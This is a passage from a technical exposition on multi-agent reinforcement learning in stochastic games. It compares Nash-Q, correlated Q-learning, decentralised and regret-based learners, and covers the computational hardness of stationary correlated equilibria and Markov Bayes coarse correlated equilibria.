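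Both assumptions can go wrong in Chicken with a costly crash. If each driver treats the other as a foe, both always yield, because yielding guarantees 2 per stage. Each then values state $G$ at 20 but receives 60, and either could gain by daring. If each treats the other as a friend, each expects the other to yield and values $G$ at 70. They dare on every visit, crash every time and receive nothing. Crashing doesn't change their behavior, because it lowers only the Q-value for both daring, and the highest Q-value in the table is still for daring against a driver who yields.

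These Q-values converge by the same contraction argument used for single agents and zero-sum games. But as the example shows, the agents' behaviour need not be an equilibrium.

Nash-Q is meant to avoid this problem. Each agent keeps Q-values for all the agents, which requires seeing everyone's actions and rewards. It treats the Q-values for the next state as the payoffs of a one-stage game, and uses its own payoff in a Nash equilibrium of that game as the value of the state. If the game has several Nash equilibria, the agents also have to pick the same one.

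Hu and Wellman (2003) prove in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that Nash Q-learning converges if each one-stage game that arises during learning has either a joint action that gives every agent its highest payoff or a saddle point. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent's payoff falls if the others deviate. The game of Chicken has neither, so the proof does not apply to it.

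The original 1998 proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to the lemma and introduces stronger assumptions under which it holds. CNRQ's convergence proof has a gap at a similar point.

The restrictions are sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. Hu and Wellman ran Nash-Q on two grid games that violated them. Learning always converged in the first game, which had a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Agents were still more likely to find a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with separate Q-learning.

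### Correlated Q-learning

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall, in *Correlated-Q Learning* (2003), replaced the Nash equilibrium with a correlated one. This makes the calculation much easier. The Q-values are fixed while the agents solve the one-stage game, so the obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ of the joint actions. One version of the method solves the linear program

$$\max_\sigma\ \sum_a\sigma(a)\sum_i Q_i(s',a)$$

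subject to $\sigma(a)\ge 0$, $\sum_a\sigma(a)=1$ and the obedience conditions of a correlated equilibrium, with the stored Q-values for $s'$ as payoffs.

Agent $i$ then uses $V_i(s')=\sum_a\sigma(a)\,Q_i(s',a)$ in its Bellman update. Like Nash-Q, the method requires each agent to see everyone's actions and rewards.

The objective determines which correlated equilibrium the agents choose. Greenwald and Hall tried four selection functions, which would lead to quite different outcomes in Chicken with a costly crash:

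| Version | What it maximises | Outcome in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The agents' total value | Both yield 78% of the time, and each driver gets 56.7 |
| Egalitarian | The value of the worst-off agent | The same |
| Republican | The value of the best-off agent | One driver always dares, for values of 70 and 20 |
| Libertarian | Each agent's own value, separately | Both drivers dare and crash |

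In the libertarian version, each agent finds the equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its part in it. The drivers choose different equilibria, so the parts they play don't form an equilibrium. The republican version doesn't determine which driver gets 70, so the drivers still need a way to break the tie.

Greenwald and Hall tested correlated Q-learning on three grid games and a small soccer game. In the grid games, two agents move toward goals on a small board and may get in each other's way. One grid game was a coordination game, one resembled the game Bach or Stravinsky, and one was a version of Chicken spread over several moves. Correlated Q-learning converged to equilibrium policies in these experiments.

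The soccer game was zero-sum and had no deterministic equilibrium. Utilitarian correlated Q-learning and the foe version of friend-or-foe-Q learned in almost the same way, and both ended with players that randomised. Ordinary Q-learning didn't converge, as its Q-values kept oscillating and the changes became smaller only because the learning rate fell. The friend version converged quickly, but to a policy that relied on the opponent scoring for the player.

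*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) later proved that certain versions converge to stationary correlated equilibria in zero-sum games and in games where all agents have the same interests. For other games, *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) lists only empirical convergence for Nash-Q and correlated Q-learning. One reason for this gap is that Q-values may not determine an equilibrium policy.

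### Learning values for one's own actions

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2015) object to the joint-action methods because these methods need large tables, compute an equilibrium at every step and require agents to exchange information. They also doubt that self-interested agents would aim at an equilibrium for its own sake, let alone agree on one. Running ordinary Q-learning and ignoring the other agents would be more natural, but the agents' estimates can then oscillate forever, even in a game with one state.

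David Leslie and E. J. Collins proposed a modified rule, called individual Q-learning, for one-state games. Each agent keeps an estimate $q(a)$ of the payoff from each of its own actions and plays

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q(b)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the agent randomises. After playing $a$ and receiving $r$, the agent corrects only that action's estimate:

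$$q(a)\leftarrow q(a)+\frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\,\big[r-q(a)\big].$$

Suppose a driver in one-state Chicken estimates 5 for yielding and 4 for daring, and so dares with probability 0.27 when $\tau=1$. If the driver dares and receives 7, an ordinary correction with $\alpha=0.05$ would raise the estimate for daring to 4.15. The approach raises it to 4.56 to make up for how rarely the driver dares.

According to Arslan and Yüksel, this rule converges in two-agent games that are zero-sum or give both agents the same payoff, but can cycle in other games. When it converges, its limit is a Nash distribution, in which each agent's randomised choice is consistent with the payoffs that the others' randomised choices produce. This is close to a Nash equilibrium when $\tau$ is small.

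The rule evaluates each action against the others' average behaviour, so it isn't aimed at correlated equilibria. Suppose two drivers take turns daring and explore only rarely. Each gets 4.5 per round on average. Because the rule divides by $\pi(a)$, a driver's estimate for daring averages the payoff that daring would give over all rounds, including those in which the other driver dares. It therefore approaches $(7+0)/2=3.5$, while the estimate for yielding approaches $(6+2)/2=4$. If the driver then always yields, the turn-taking ends.

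A regret learner would continue to take turns. It compares the two actions separately for the rounds in which it dared and those in which it yielded. Yielding would have lowered its payoff by 1 when it dared, and daring would have lowered it by 2 when it yielded, so it has no regret for either choice.

### Keeping policies fixed while everyone learns

Arslan and Yüksel extend independent learning to games with several states by dividing time into exploration phases, like those of the single-bit method in the previous section. During each phase, an agent follows one deterministic stationary policy, apart from occasional random actions, and runs ordinary Q-learning on its own rewards to learn which policies are best against the other agents.

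When the phase ends, an agent keeps its policy if every action the policy prescribes is within a small tolerance of the best. If not, the agent keeps the policy with a fixed probability, called inertia, and otherwise switches to a randomly chosen near-best policy.

Inertia prevents the agents from endlessly switching strategies at the same time. In the fishing game, suppose one fleet fishes lightly and the other hard. The first fleet would do better by fishing hard, and the second by fishing lightly. If both switched after every phase, they would swap strategies forever. With an inertia of 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance after each phase that exactly one fleet switches, which takes them to an equilibrium, so they need two phases on average. Either fleet is equally likely to be the one that switches, so they are as likely to end up both fishing hard as both fishing lightly.

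The tolerance has to be small. A fleet that fishes hard beside a light-fishing one would gain only 0.7 by switching to its best policy. With a tolerance of 1, it would never switch, so the two fleets could only end up both fishing hard. With a tolerance above 2, both fleets would be satisfied immediately and stay at a pair of policies that isn't an equilibrium.

The proof covers weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents starting from any combination of deterministic policies can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time, each to a best response that is strictly better than its current policy. The class includes all games where the agents have the same costs and discount factor. It also includes the fishing game and Chicken with a costly crash, but not a repeated game of Matching Pennies, because one player always wants to switch.

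Arslan and Yüksel prove that if every phase is long enough, the probability that the agents are at an equilibrium is as close to 1 as desired in every sufficiently late phase. If the phases also grow fast enough, the policies converge to a single equilibrium. The proof requires that some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other, and that the agents experiment rarely but never stop. The agents observe only the state and their own costs, but they must all start and end their phases at the same time.

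Like the single-bit method, this one can reach only the lopsided equilibria in Chicken.

### Learning continuously at different speeds

Other methods let agents revise their policies at every stage. Muhammed Sayin, Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues combined individual Q-learning with state values in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021). Each agent corrects the estimates for its own actions with the sample $r+\gamma v(s')$, which is also the payoff used in the own-payoff regret loop. It then plays a smoothed best response to these estimates and updates the state values $v$ in smaller steps. The method has a convergence guarantee for two-agent zero-sum games.

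*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* adds a policy that changes gradually, at an intermediate speed. At each stage, the agent makes three kinds of correction:

$$\begin{aligned}
q(s,a)&\leftarrow q(s,a)+\frac{\lambda_n}{\pi(a\mid s)}\big[r+\gamma v(s')-q(s,a)\big],\\
\pi(\cdot\mid s)&\leftarrow\pi(\cdot\mid s)+\alpha_n\big[b_\varepsilon(s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big],\\
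v(s)&\leftarrow v(s)+\beta_n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)-v(s)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $b_\varepsilon(s)$ plays the action with the highest $q$, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action uniformly at random. The first correction applies only to the state and action that just occurred, and the other two apply to every state. The step sizes are powers of the stage number $n$, for example $n^{-0.60}$ for the action values, $n^{-0.95}$ for the policy and $n^{-1}$ for the state values. The action values have the largest steps because they must track the other agents' changing policies.

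In a two-agent zero-sum game, the state values follow the minimax values of the one-stage games, so the usual contraction argument applies. Games in which all agents receive the same reward need a different proof, because their equilibria can have different values. When one agent improves its policy, the reward rises for everyone. Noisy estimates and simultaneous changes can lower the values, but the proof shows that later declines become negligible. Since the values are bounded, they converge, and the policies then settle on a Nash equilibrium of the resulting one-stage games.

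The proof assumes that every state can follow every other state, whatever the agents do. Neither Chicken with a costly crash nor the fishing game satisfies this condition.

In the limit, play is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max|r|$$

by changing its policy. The simulations used $\varepsilon=0.002$, $\gamma=0.8$ and rewards of at most 1, so the bound was 0.1, compared with a largest possible value of 5. They tested random games with three states and three actions per agent, with two agents in the zero-sum case and three in the shared-reward case. Over ten million stages, the average gain from deviating fell below the bound in both.

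### How much must each agent store?

The difference in table size grows quickly with the number of agents. With 10 agents, 5 actions each and 100 states, there are $5^{10}$ joint actions in each state, so a joint-action table has 976,562,500 entries. Agents that acted once a second and never repeated an entry would need 31 years to try them all. In Nash-Q and correlated Q-learning, each agent keeps one such table for each of the ten agents, which takes about 78 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. In correlated Q-learning, the agents would also have to solve a linear program with 9,765,625 unknown probabilities and 200 obedience conditions at every stage.

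An own-action table has only 500 entries. The actor-dual-critic method stores this table along with 500 action probabilities and 100 state values, for a total of 1,100 numbers. The own-payoff regret loop replaces the Q-values with 2,000 pairwise regrets, since each of the 5 actions has 4 alternatives in each of the 100 states. With its 500 action probabilities and 100 state values, it stores 2,600 numbers.

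The regret loop needs more than twice as much memory as the actor-dual-critic method, but both need far less than the joint-action methods. The extra memory lets the agent judge alternatives separately for each action it played, as a correlated equilibrium requires.

### When is Q-learning the better choice?

In a two-agent zero-sum game, correlation can't raise either agent's value, and Q-learning has the stronger proofs. An agent that can see its opponent's actions can use minimax-Q, which also prepares it for opponents that don't follow any particular learning rule. An agent that sees only its own payoffs can use the two-speed or three-speed methods.

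Q-learning is also a better choice when all agents share the same reward. A correlated policy averages over joint actions, so it can't do better than always playing the best one. The main problem is avoiding inferior equilibria. Wang and Sandholm gave the first algorithm that converges with probability one to an optimal Nash equilibrium in any game of this kind. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) later gave a method that doesn't require agents to share their actions.

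If a game is weakly acyclic and any deterministic equilibrium is good enough, exploration phases are a simple choice with a proof. When there are only a few agents and they can all see each other's actions and rewards, correlated Q-learning has the advantage of letting its designer choose between total value and fairness.

Regret updates are most attractive when many agents have partly conflicting interests and each sees only its own payoffs. Even then, correlation may not help much. In Chicken with a large penalty for crashing, the best correlated equilibrium gives each driver 56.7, while the Nash equilibrium in which both randomise gives 55.0. But independent learners may not stay at that Nash equilibrium. If one driver starts to dare slightly more often, the other does better by yielding, which makes daring even more attractive to the first. This can lead to unequal values of 70 for the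 first driver and 20 for the other.

The table compares the Q-learning methods with the own-payoff value-and-regret loop.

| Method | Observes, besides the state | Stores | Computes at each stage | Aims at | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Both agents' actions, own rewards | One joint-action table | A linear program | Minimax equilibrium | Converges in two-agent zero-sum games |
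| Friend-or-foe-Q | All actions, own rewards | One joint-action table | A maximum or a linear program | Best outcome with friends, safest against foes | Q-values converge, but play may not be an equilibrium |
| Nash-Q | All actions and rewards | A joint-action table for every agent | A Nash equilibrium | Nash equilibrium | Converges under strong restrictions on the one-stage games |
| Correlated Q-learning | All actions and rewards | A joint-action table for every agent | One or more linear programs | Correlated equilibrium | Some versions converge in zero-sum and common-interest games |
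| Exploration phases | Own actions and rewards | Own-action values and a policy | One Q-value correction | Deterministic Nash equilibrium | Converges in weakly acyclic games |
| Decentralised Q-learning | Own actions and rewards | Own-action and state values | Small corrections and a smoothed response | Approximate Nash equilibrium | Converges in two-agent zero-sum games |
| Actor-dual-critic | Own actions and rewards | Own-action values, a policy and state values | Small corrections | Approximate Nash equilibrium | Converges in two-agent zero-sum and identical-interest games |
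| Value-and-regret loop | Own actions and rewards | Pairwise regrets, a policy and state values | Small corrections | Stationary correlated equilibrium | No convergence theorem |

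## Can any such rule succeed in every game?

Nobody has proved that any of these rules reaches a stationary correlated equilibrium in every general-sum game, and better proofs alone may not solve the problem. In some games, Q-values contain too little information to determine how the agents should behave. In others, a stationary equilibrium is hard to compute even with full knowledge of the game. Agents that learn separately also have trouble keeping their regret low, because a deviating agent can learn from what it sees during play.

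### A game in which value iteration cycles

In 2005, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, described a small game that we can picture as two players with a ball. Whoever holds the ball either keeps it or sends it to the other player, who has no choice to make at that stage. The state is the player who holds the ball, and the discount factor is 3/4. Player 1's reward comes first:

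| Holder | Keeps the ball | Sends the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Player 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 always sends the ball, player 2 does best by sending it back, to earn another 3 the next time it arrives. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 does best by keeping the ball. Player 2 should then keep it too, in which case player 1 should send. So no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium.

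The game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Keeping the ball forever is worth $1/(1-0.75)=4$ to player 1, so sending it must also be worth 4. Player 2's possession must therefore be worth $4/0.75=16/3$ to player 1. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, that value is $7-4q$, so $q=5/12$. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 must send with probability 2/3. Only one player has a choice at a time, so there are no simultaneous choices for a device to correlate, and this Nash equilibrium is also the only stationary correlated equilibrium.

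The equilibrium Q-values are:

| | Player 1 keeps | Player 1 sends | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to player 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Value to player 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Each player is indifferent when holding the ball, so this table is consistent with any probability of sending. Suppose player 2 receives 1/4 instead of 0 both when player 1 keeps the ball and when player 2 sends it. All eight Q-values stay the same, but player 1 must now send with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium, so a method that derives its policy from Q-values alone can't find the equilibrium in both.

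Value iteration, the version of these methods for a known game, runs into trouble even earlier. In every round, it computes Q-values from the current state values, solves the one-stage game in each state and replaces all the state values with the results. In the ball game, Nash-Q's and correlated Q-learning's ways of solving the one-stage game both amount to choosing the holder's better action. If all values start at zero, the choices soon repeat every five rounds, and the values approach this cycle:

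| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's value when holding | Player 2's value when holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends | Keeps | 6.10 | 4.28 |
| Sends | Sends | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| Keeps | Sends | 6.12 | 4.66 |
| Keeps | Keeps | 5.59 | 4.49 |
| Keeps | Keeps | 5.19 | 4.37 |

The values never reach the equilibrium value of 4. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among the one-stage equilibria makes the values converge to the stationary equilibrium from this starting point.

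The cycle is itself an equilibrium if the players have a shared clock. Each round of value iteration computes the actions for the stage before the one computed in the previous round, so the players follow the rows from bottom to top and then start again. At every stage, the holder's action is the best one given what will follow. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. In 26% of randomly generated games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player, none of eight update rules converged to a stationary equilibrium. Value iteration using the correlated equilibrium with the highest total value converged to a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of all the games.

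### Does this rule out small corrections?

CNRQ and the own-payoff loop don't derive their policies from Q-values alone, so the result about twin games doesn't apply to them. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that storing state values alongside Q-values might avoid the problem.

The cycling also depends on replacing the values completely in each round. Suppose that all the state values instead move toward the same targets in very small steps, at equal speeds. Let $u$ be how much player 1 would gain by sending rather than keeping, given the current values, and let $w$ be the same for player 2. While player 2 sends, $u$ tends to fall, and while player 2 keeps, it tends to rise. Player 1's choice pushes $w$ in the opposite way, so the two gains circle around zero. But the quantity

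$$\tfrac12u^++u^-+\tfrac74w^++\tfrac54w^-$$

falls exponentially along the smooth path, where $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of $u$. The circles therefore shrink, and the values converge to those of the stationary equilibrium. The players keep switching between sending and keeping, so the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 appear only as averages over time.

So the ball game is not a counterexample to small Bellman corrections, but it supports them only weakly, because real learners correct different states at different speeds and the calculation applies only to this game.

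### Sets of values instead of single values

Another response is to store a set of achievable payoff lists for each state instead of a single value, where each list gives one payoff per agent. Chris Murray and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a Bellman update of this kind in 2007. To update a state's set, the agents are promised, for each joint action, a list from the next state's set. If an agent disobeys a recommendation, the others switch to the list that is worst for that agent. The new set contains every payoff list that some device can achieve with such promises and threats while making obedience worthwhile.

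This update can't cycle if it starts with sets that contain every conceivable payoff. A larger set of promises allows everything that a smaller one does, so the sets can only shrink from one round to the next. The remaining payoffs are those of all correlated equilibria in which behaviour may depend on the history. In the ball game, these include the payoffs of both the stationary equilibrium and the five-stage cycle.

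The computation required grows quickly with the number of agents, because the sets have one dimension per agent. On a grid with 20 payoff levels per agent, two agents need 400 points per state and ten agents need about ten trillion. Liam Mac Dermed and Charles Isbell later gave an approximation whose running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, but still exponential in the number of agents. The method also requires everyone's rewards, and the agents have to agree on one element of the set and remember the history. It therefore solves a known game, and agents that learn only from their own payoffs can't use it as it stands.

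### Why stationary equilibria are hard to compute

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. The standard example is End-of-the-Line, which concerns a network whose nodes are all the strings of $m$ bits. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and two small circuits compute its predecessor and successor. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another start or an end. The path must end somewhere, but with 50 bits, following it may take more than a quadrillion steps.

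Daskalakis and colleagues prove that computing a perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even in two-player, turn-based games when the discount factor is 1/2 and the error tolerance is fixed. Every stationary CE is also a perfect stationary CCE, so computing a stationary CE is at least as hard.

The proof starts from a generalised circuit, a network of gates whose values lie between 0 and 1. Some gates add values and others compare them, and the connections may form loops. An assignment of values that approximately satisfies every gate always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard. Daskalakis and colleagues turn each gate into a few states of a game. Each state has one controlling player, who chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the probability of action 1 represents a value in the circuit.

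The rewards and transitions then force these probabilities to obey the gates. For example, suppose a player can move to state $x$ or state $y$, and earns 1 there if that state's controller plays action 1. The player will choose the state where action 1 is more likely, so this choice compares the two probabilities. Rewards can also force an intermediate probability. In the ball game, player 1 had to send with probability 2/3 to keep player 2 indifferent, and changing two rewards moved that probability to 1/2.

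This would be most of the proof if a different player controlled each state. With only two players, the rewards for one gate could interfere with those for another, so Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit to prevent this. An approximate equilibrium of the resulting game then gives a solution to the circuit. Allowing correlation doesn't make an equilibrium easier to find, because only one player acts at a time, so every CCE is in effect a Nash equilibrium.

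The weaker, non-perfect stationary CCE only has to prevent gains from the initial distribution of states, so it can hold even if some gates fail. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it is PPAD-hard to compute when the error must shrink in proportion to one over the number of states. Their hardness result for a fixed error assumes a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. In the formulation given in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the conjecture states that the circuit problem remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company OpenAI has announced a proof of this conjecture.

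According to D'Andrea and Light, in 2026 Farina and co-authors extended the hardness of stationary CCE to single-controller games, where only one player's actions affect the next state. These games are close to the easy case where no player affects the state and one can solve a separate linear program in each state. Brown gives an efficient way to reach a normal-form CCE in single-controller games with a last stage, so much of the difficulty seems to come from requiring a stationary policy.

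### Fast convergence and convergence in the limit

Suppose every agent followed a rule whose updates take little computation, and play always came close to a stationary CCE within a number of stages polynomial in the size of the game. A computer could then find the equilibrium by simulating the game and all the agents. This would solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time, at least using a randomized algorithm. Unless that is possible, no such rule exists, regardless of what the agents observe.

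The argument doesn't apply to a rule that takes exponentially many stages. For a turn-taking game with two actions per state, one could in principle test every policy whose probabilities are multiples of 0.01. There are about 10,000 such policies with two states and $10^{40}$ with twenty. This search eventually ends, and a learning rule could likewise converge in every game but take too long to be useful in large ones. PPAD-hardness also concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast learning in zero-sum games or in the fishing game.

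It is therefore still an open question whether the own-payoff loop converges in the limit. A proof that it does would be a strong result, because the loop would have to find stationary Nash equilibria in turn-taking games, where correlation does not make the problem easier as it does in one-state games.

### When every agent learns separately

Agents can have low regret without settling on a stationary policy. This is easy in a one-state game, because a regret rule keeps regret low against any opponents. Brown shows that the same approach fails in games with several states. If both the rewards and the transitions may change adversarially, keeping regret low against the best nonstationary policy is NP-hard, even in three-stage episodes.

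In self-play, however, the other agents use the same learning rule and don't try to cause harm. Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade showed in 2023 that even then, no fast algorithm can achieve low regret in every general-sum game with a last stage, unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. Low regret is so demanding because the alternatives in their regret measure include policies that depend on the history of the episode.

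To see why, take a two-player one-stage game and let the agents play it $H$ times in each episode, seeing each other's past actions. After $T$ episodes, they have used $T$ pairs of policies, randomising independently within each pair. Suppose one of these episodes is drawn at random and one agent may deviate. It doesn't know which episode was drawn, but each of its opponent's actions gives it some evidence. Telling 10,000 episodes apart takes only about 13 bits, so in a long enough episode the agent can soon predict its opponent almost as well as if it knew which one was drawn. If neither agent can gain by deviating even then, their behaviour at some stage must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-stage game. Low regret would therefore provide a way to compute Nash equilibria.

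This can't happen in a one-stage episode, which ends before the deviating agent has learned anything. A device that makes a fresh draw at every stage also prevents it, because the agent then can't infer anything about later recommendations from earlier actions. Agents can imitate such a device by using shared random numbers.

Yorulmaz and colleagues adapted the argument to discounted games in September 2026. They consider lists of policy profiles whose average is an approximate CCE, where the agents randomise independently in each profile. They prove that, for any fixed discount factor and any polynomial bound on the list's length, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a list with an error below some inverse polynomial in the size of the game. This holds even for a central computer that knows the whole game, so it also applies to separate learners. Their learning algorithm takes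 slightly more than polynomial time, so it comes close to this limit.

The proof for discounted games needs a stronger assumption than the proof for games with a last stage. In a discounted game, stage $H$ has only $\gamma^{H-1}$ times the weight of the first. If the one-stage game has $n$ actions per player, $H$ can therefore grow only like $\log n$ before that weight falls below every inverse polynomial in $n$. With so few stages, the deviating agent gets enough information only if the Nash equilibrium may have a fixed error. Algorithms that run in time about $n^{\log n}$ already exist for that problem, so Yorulmaz and colleagues assume "ETH for PPAD", which rules out anything much faster.

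Neither D'Andrea and Light nor Yorulmaz and colleagues settle whether separate learners can keep regret low when the alternatives are limited to policies that ignore the earlier history. Measuring regret one action at a time avoids the obstacle but gives a weaker equilibrium.

### Does ETH for PPAD still stand?

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. It says that with $n$ variables, this takes at least $2^{cn}$ time for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026, OpenAI and another AI company, Anthropic, released algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

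$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The saving is real but small. Ignoring constants, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for $10^{100}$.

ETH for PPAD is a similar claim about End-of-the-Line, where $n$ is the total size of the two circuits. One can write the circuits, and the condition that the unknown node is an end of a path, as a 3SAT formula whose size is proportional to $n$. Repeated calls to the new 3SAT algorithms then find the node one bit at a time, so End-of-the-Line also takes less than $2^{cn}$ time for every constant $c>0$, if $n$ is large enough.

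Yorulmaz and colleagues assume a lower bound of $2^{cn}$, which is false. The original assumption, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016, is a weaker lower bound of about $2^{n/(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms don't contradict it, because they save less than a factor of $\log n$ in the exponent. The proof by Yorulmaz and colleagues depends on Aviad Rubinstein's lower bound for approximate Nash equilibria, which needs only the original assumption, so their result still holds if we replace their assumption with the original one.

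It would even survive some much faster algorithms. Rubinstein's reduction turns circuits of size $n$ into a one-stage game with about $N=2^{\sqrt n}$ actions, a blowup that *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) describes. If End-of-the-Line took $2^{n^{\beta}}$ time, finding the Nash equilibrium would take about

$$N^{(\log N)^{2\beta-1}},$$

which is more than polynomial whenever $\beta>1/2$. An algorithm with $\beta=0.6$ would refute even the original ETH for PPAD. But if nothing faster existed, polynomial-time learning of the kind that Yorulmaz and colleagues rule out would still be impossible.

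It is harder to judge how plausible the original version still is. Brunner and colleagues suggest basing lower bounds on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. If that conjecture fails, so does ETH for PPAD, because End-of-the-Line can be encoded as a formula of proportional length. The converse isn't known to hold, so ETH for PPAD is the riskier assumption.

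The PPAD-hardness of stationary CCE depends on neither hypothesis. The reduction from circuits to games is a theorem, and we need to assume only that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithms to conclude that fast learning is impossible. The algorithms known as of October 2026 are still very far from polynomial.

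## What does play approach when the policies never settle?

When learners fail to find a stationary equilibrium, their record of play can still approach a set of equilibria. In a one-state game, if the players have low external regret, the record approaches the set of CCEs even if no player's behaviour ever settles. D'Andrea and Light prove a similar result for every finite discounted stochastic game, where the record approaches a set of equilibria they call Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria (MBCCE). One of their two algorithms achieves this using only each agent's own payoffs.

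### A lottery over whole policies

A policy profile gives each agent a stationary policy, and the agents randomise independently when they follow it. We can define an MBCCE by imagining a referee who does the following:

1. The referee draws a profile $\pi$ from a lottery $\nu$ that everyone knows.
2. The referee draws a state $s$ with probability $d_\pi(s)$, the share of time that play under $\pi$ spends in $s$ in the long run.
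3. The agents see the state but not the profile. The referee draws a joint action from $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$.
4. Before hearing its part, an agent may commit to a fixed action $b$ for this stage. From the next stage on, everyone follows $\pi$, including an agent that deviated.

The lottery is an MBCCE if no agent gains from committing to any action in any state that occurs with positive probability. For a lottery over finitely many profiles, this means that for every agent $i$, state $s$ and action $b$,

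$$\sum_{\pi}\nu(\pi)\,d_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s,b)-V_i^{\pi}(s)\big]\le 0.$$

The bracket is the agent's gain from playing $b$ once and then returning to $\pi$.

The word "Bayes" refers to what the agents can infer from the state. In D'Andrea and Light's investment game, investing in the bad state makes a move to the good state more likely. Suppose the lottery chooses with equal probability between a profile in which nobody invests and one in which both agents always invest in the bad state and never in the good one. If nobody invests, play stays in the bad state forever once it gets there, while under the other profile it spends 3/11 of its time there. So an agent that sees the bad state should believe with probability 11/14 that nobody invests. D'Andrea and Light take the idea that an agent sees the state first from Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos's *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*,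 where a player learns its own type, such as its value for an item at auction, before committing to an action.

In a game with one state, an MBCCE is just a CCE. If the lottery always picks the same profile and play under it visits every state, the profile is a stationary Nash equilibrium. Every finite discounted game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, so it also has an MBCCE.

The definition places no conditions on behaviour in states that play never reaches. Suppose nobody invests in the bad state, but both agents would invest in the good one, where investing is a waste. Their wasted investment makes the good state less attractive, so an agent would lose 1/6 by investing once in the bad state. If play starts in the bad state, the agents stay there forever, and this is an equilibrium under the definition. A learner that explores would still reach the good state occasionally and could find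 out that investing there is a waste.

### More equilibria in the investment game

As the second section showed, this game has only three stationary Nash equilibria, and stationary correlated policies add no investment probabilities beyond those in these equilibria. A lottery over profiles does add new investment probabilities.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 invest in the bad state, and suppose neither invests in the good state. Solving the Bellman equations shows that investing now rather than not investing changes agent 1's expected return by

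$$\frac{1-2y}{6+4(x+y)}.$$

Now let the lottery choose each of two profiles with equal probability. The table lists agent 1's gains from committing to an action in the bad state.

| Profile | Agent 1 invests | Agent 2 invests | Gain from investing | Gain from not investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 of the time | Never | +1/26 | −2/26 |
| B | Never | 2/3 of the time | −1/26 | 0 |

Both profiles lead to the bad state equally often, so agent 1 still considers them equally likely after seeing that state. Its average gain is 0 from investing and −1/26 from not investing. The same holds for agent 2, so the lottery is an MBCCE.

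Each agent invests with probability 1/3 on average. If we replaced the lottery with a single stationary policy with these probabilities, both agents would want to invest more, because the other's probability is below 1/2. The lottery avoids this by linking what an agent does now to what the other agent will do later. When agent 1 is likely to invest, agent 2 won't invest on later visits either, which makes reaching the good state more valuable. A stationary device makes a new draw at every visit, so it can't create this link.

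D'Andrea and Light show that the agents' common investment probability can be anywhere from 1/3 to 12/17 (about 0.71). The lottery reaches the upper end by using three profiles, in which only agent 1 invests, only agent 2 invests, or both invest. An agent who sees the bad state must assign these profiles probabilities of 5/17, 5/17 and 7/17, respectively.

Given a list of profiles, one can evaluate each profile, calculate its state frequencies and then find the lottery with a linear program. This works because the Q-values depend on the profiles but not on the lottery's probabilities. Choosing a good list for a large game is a separate problem.

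### Regret without an imagined history

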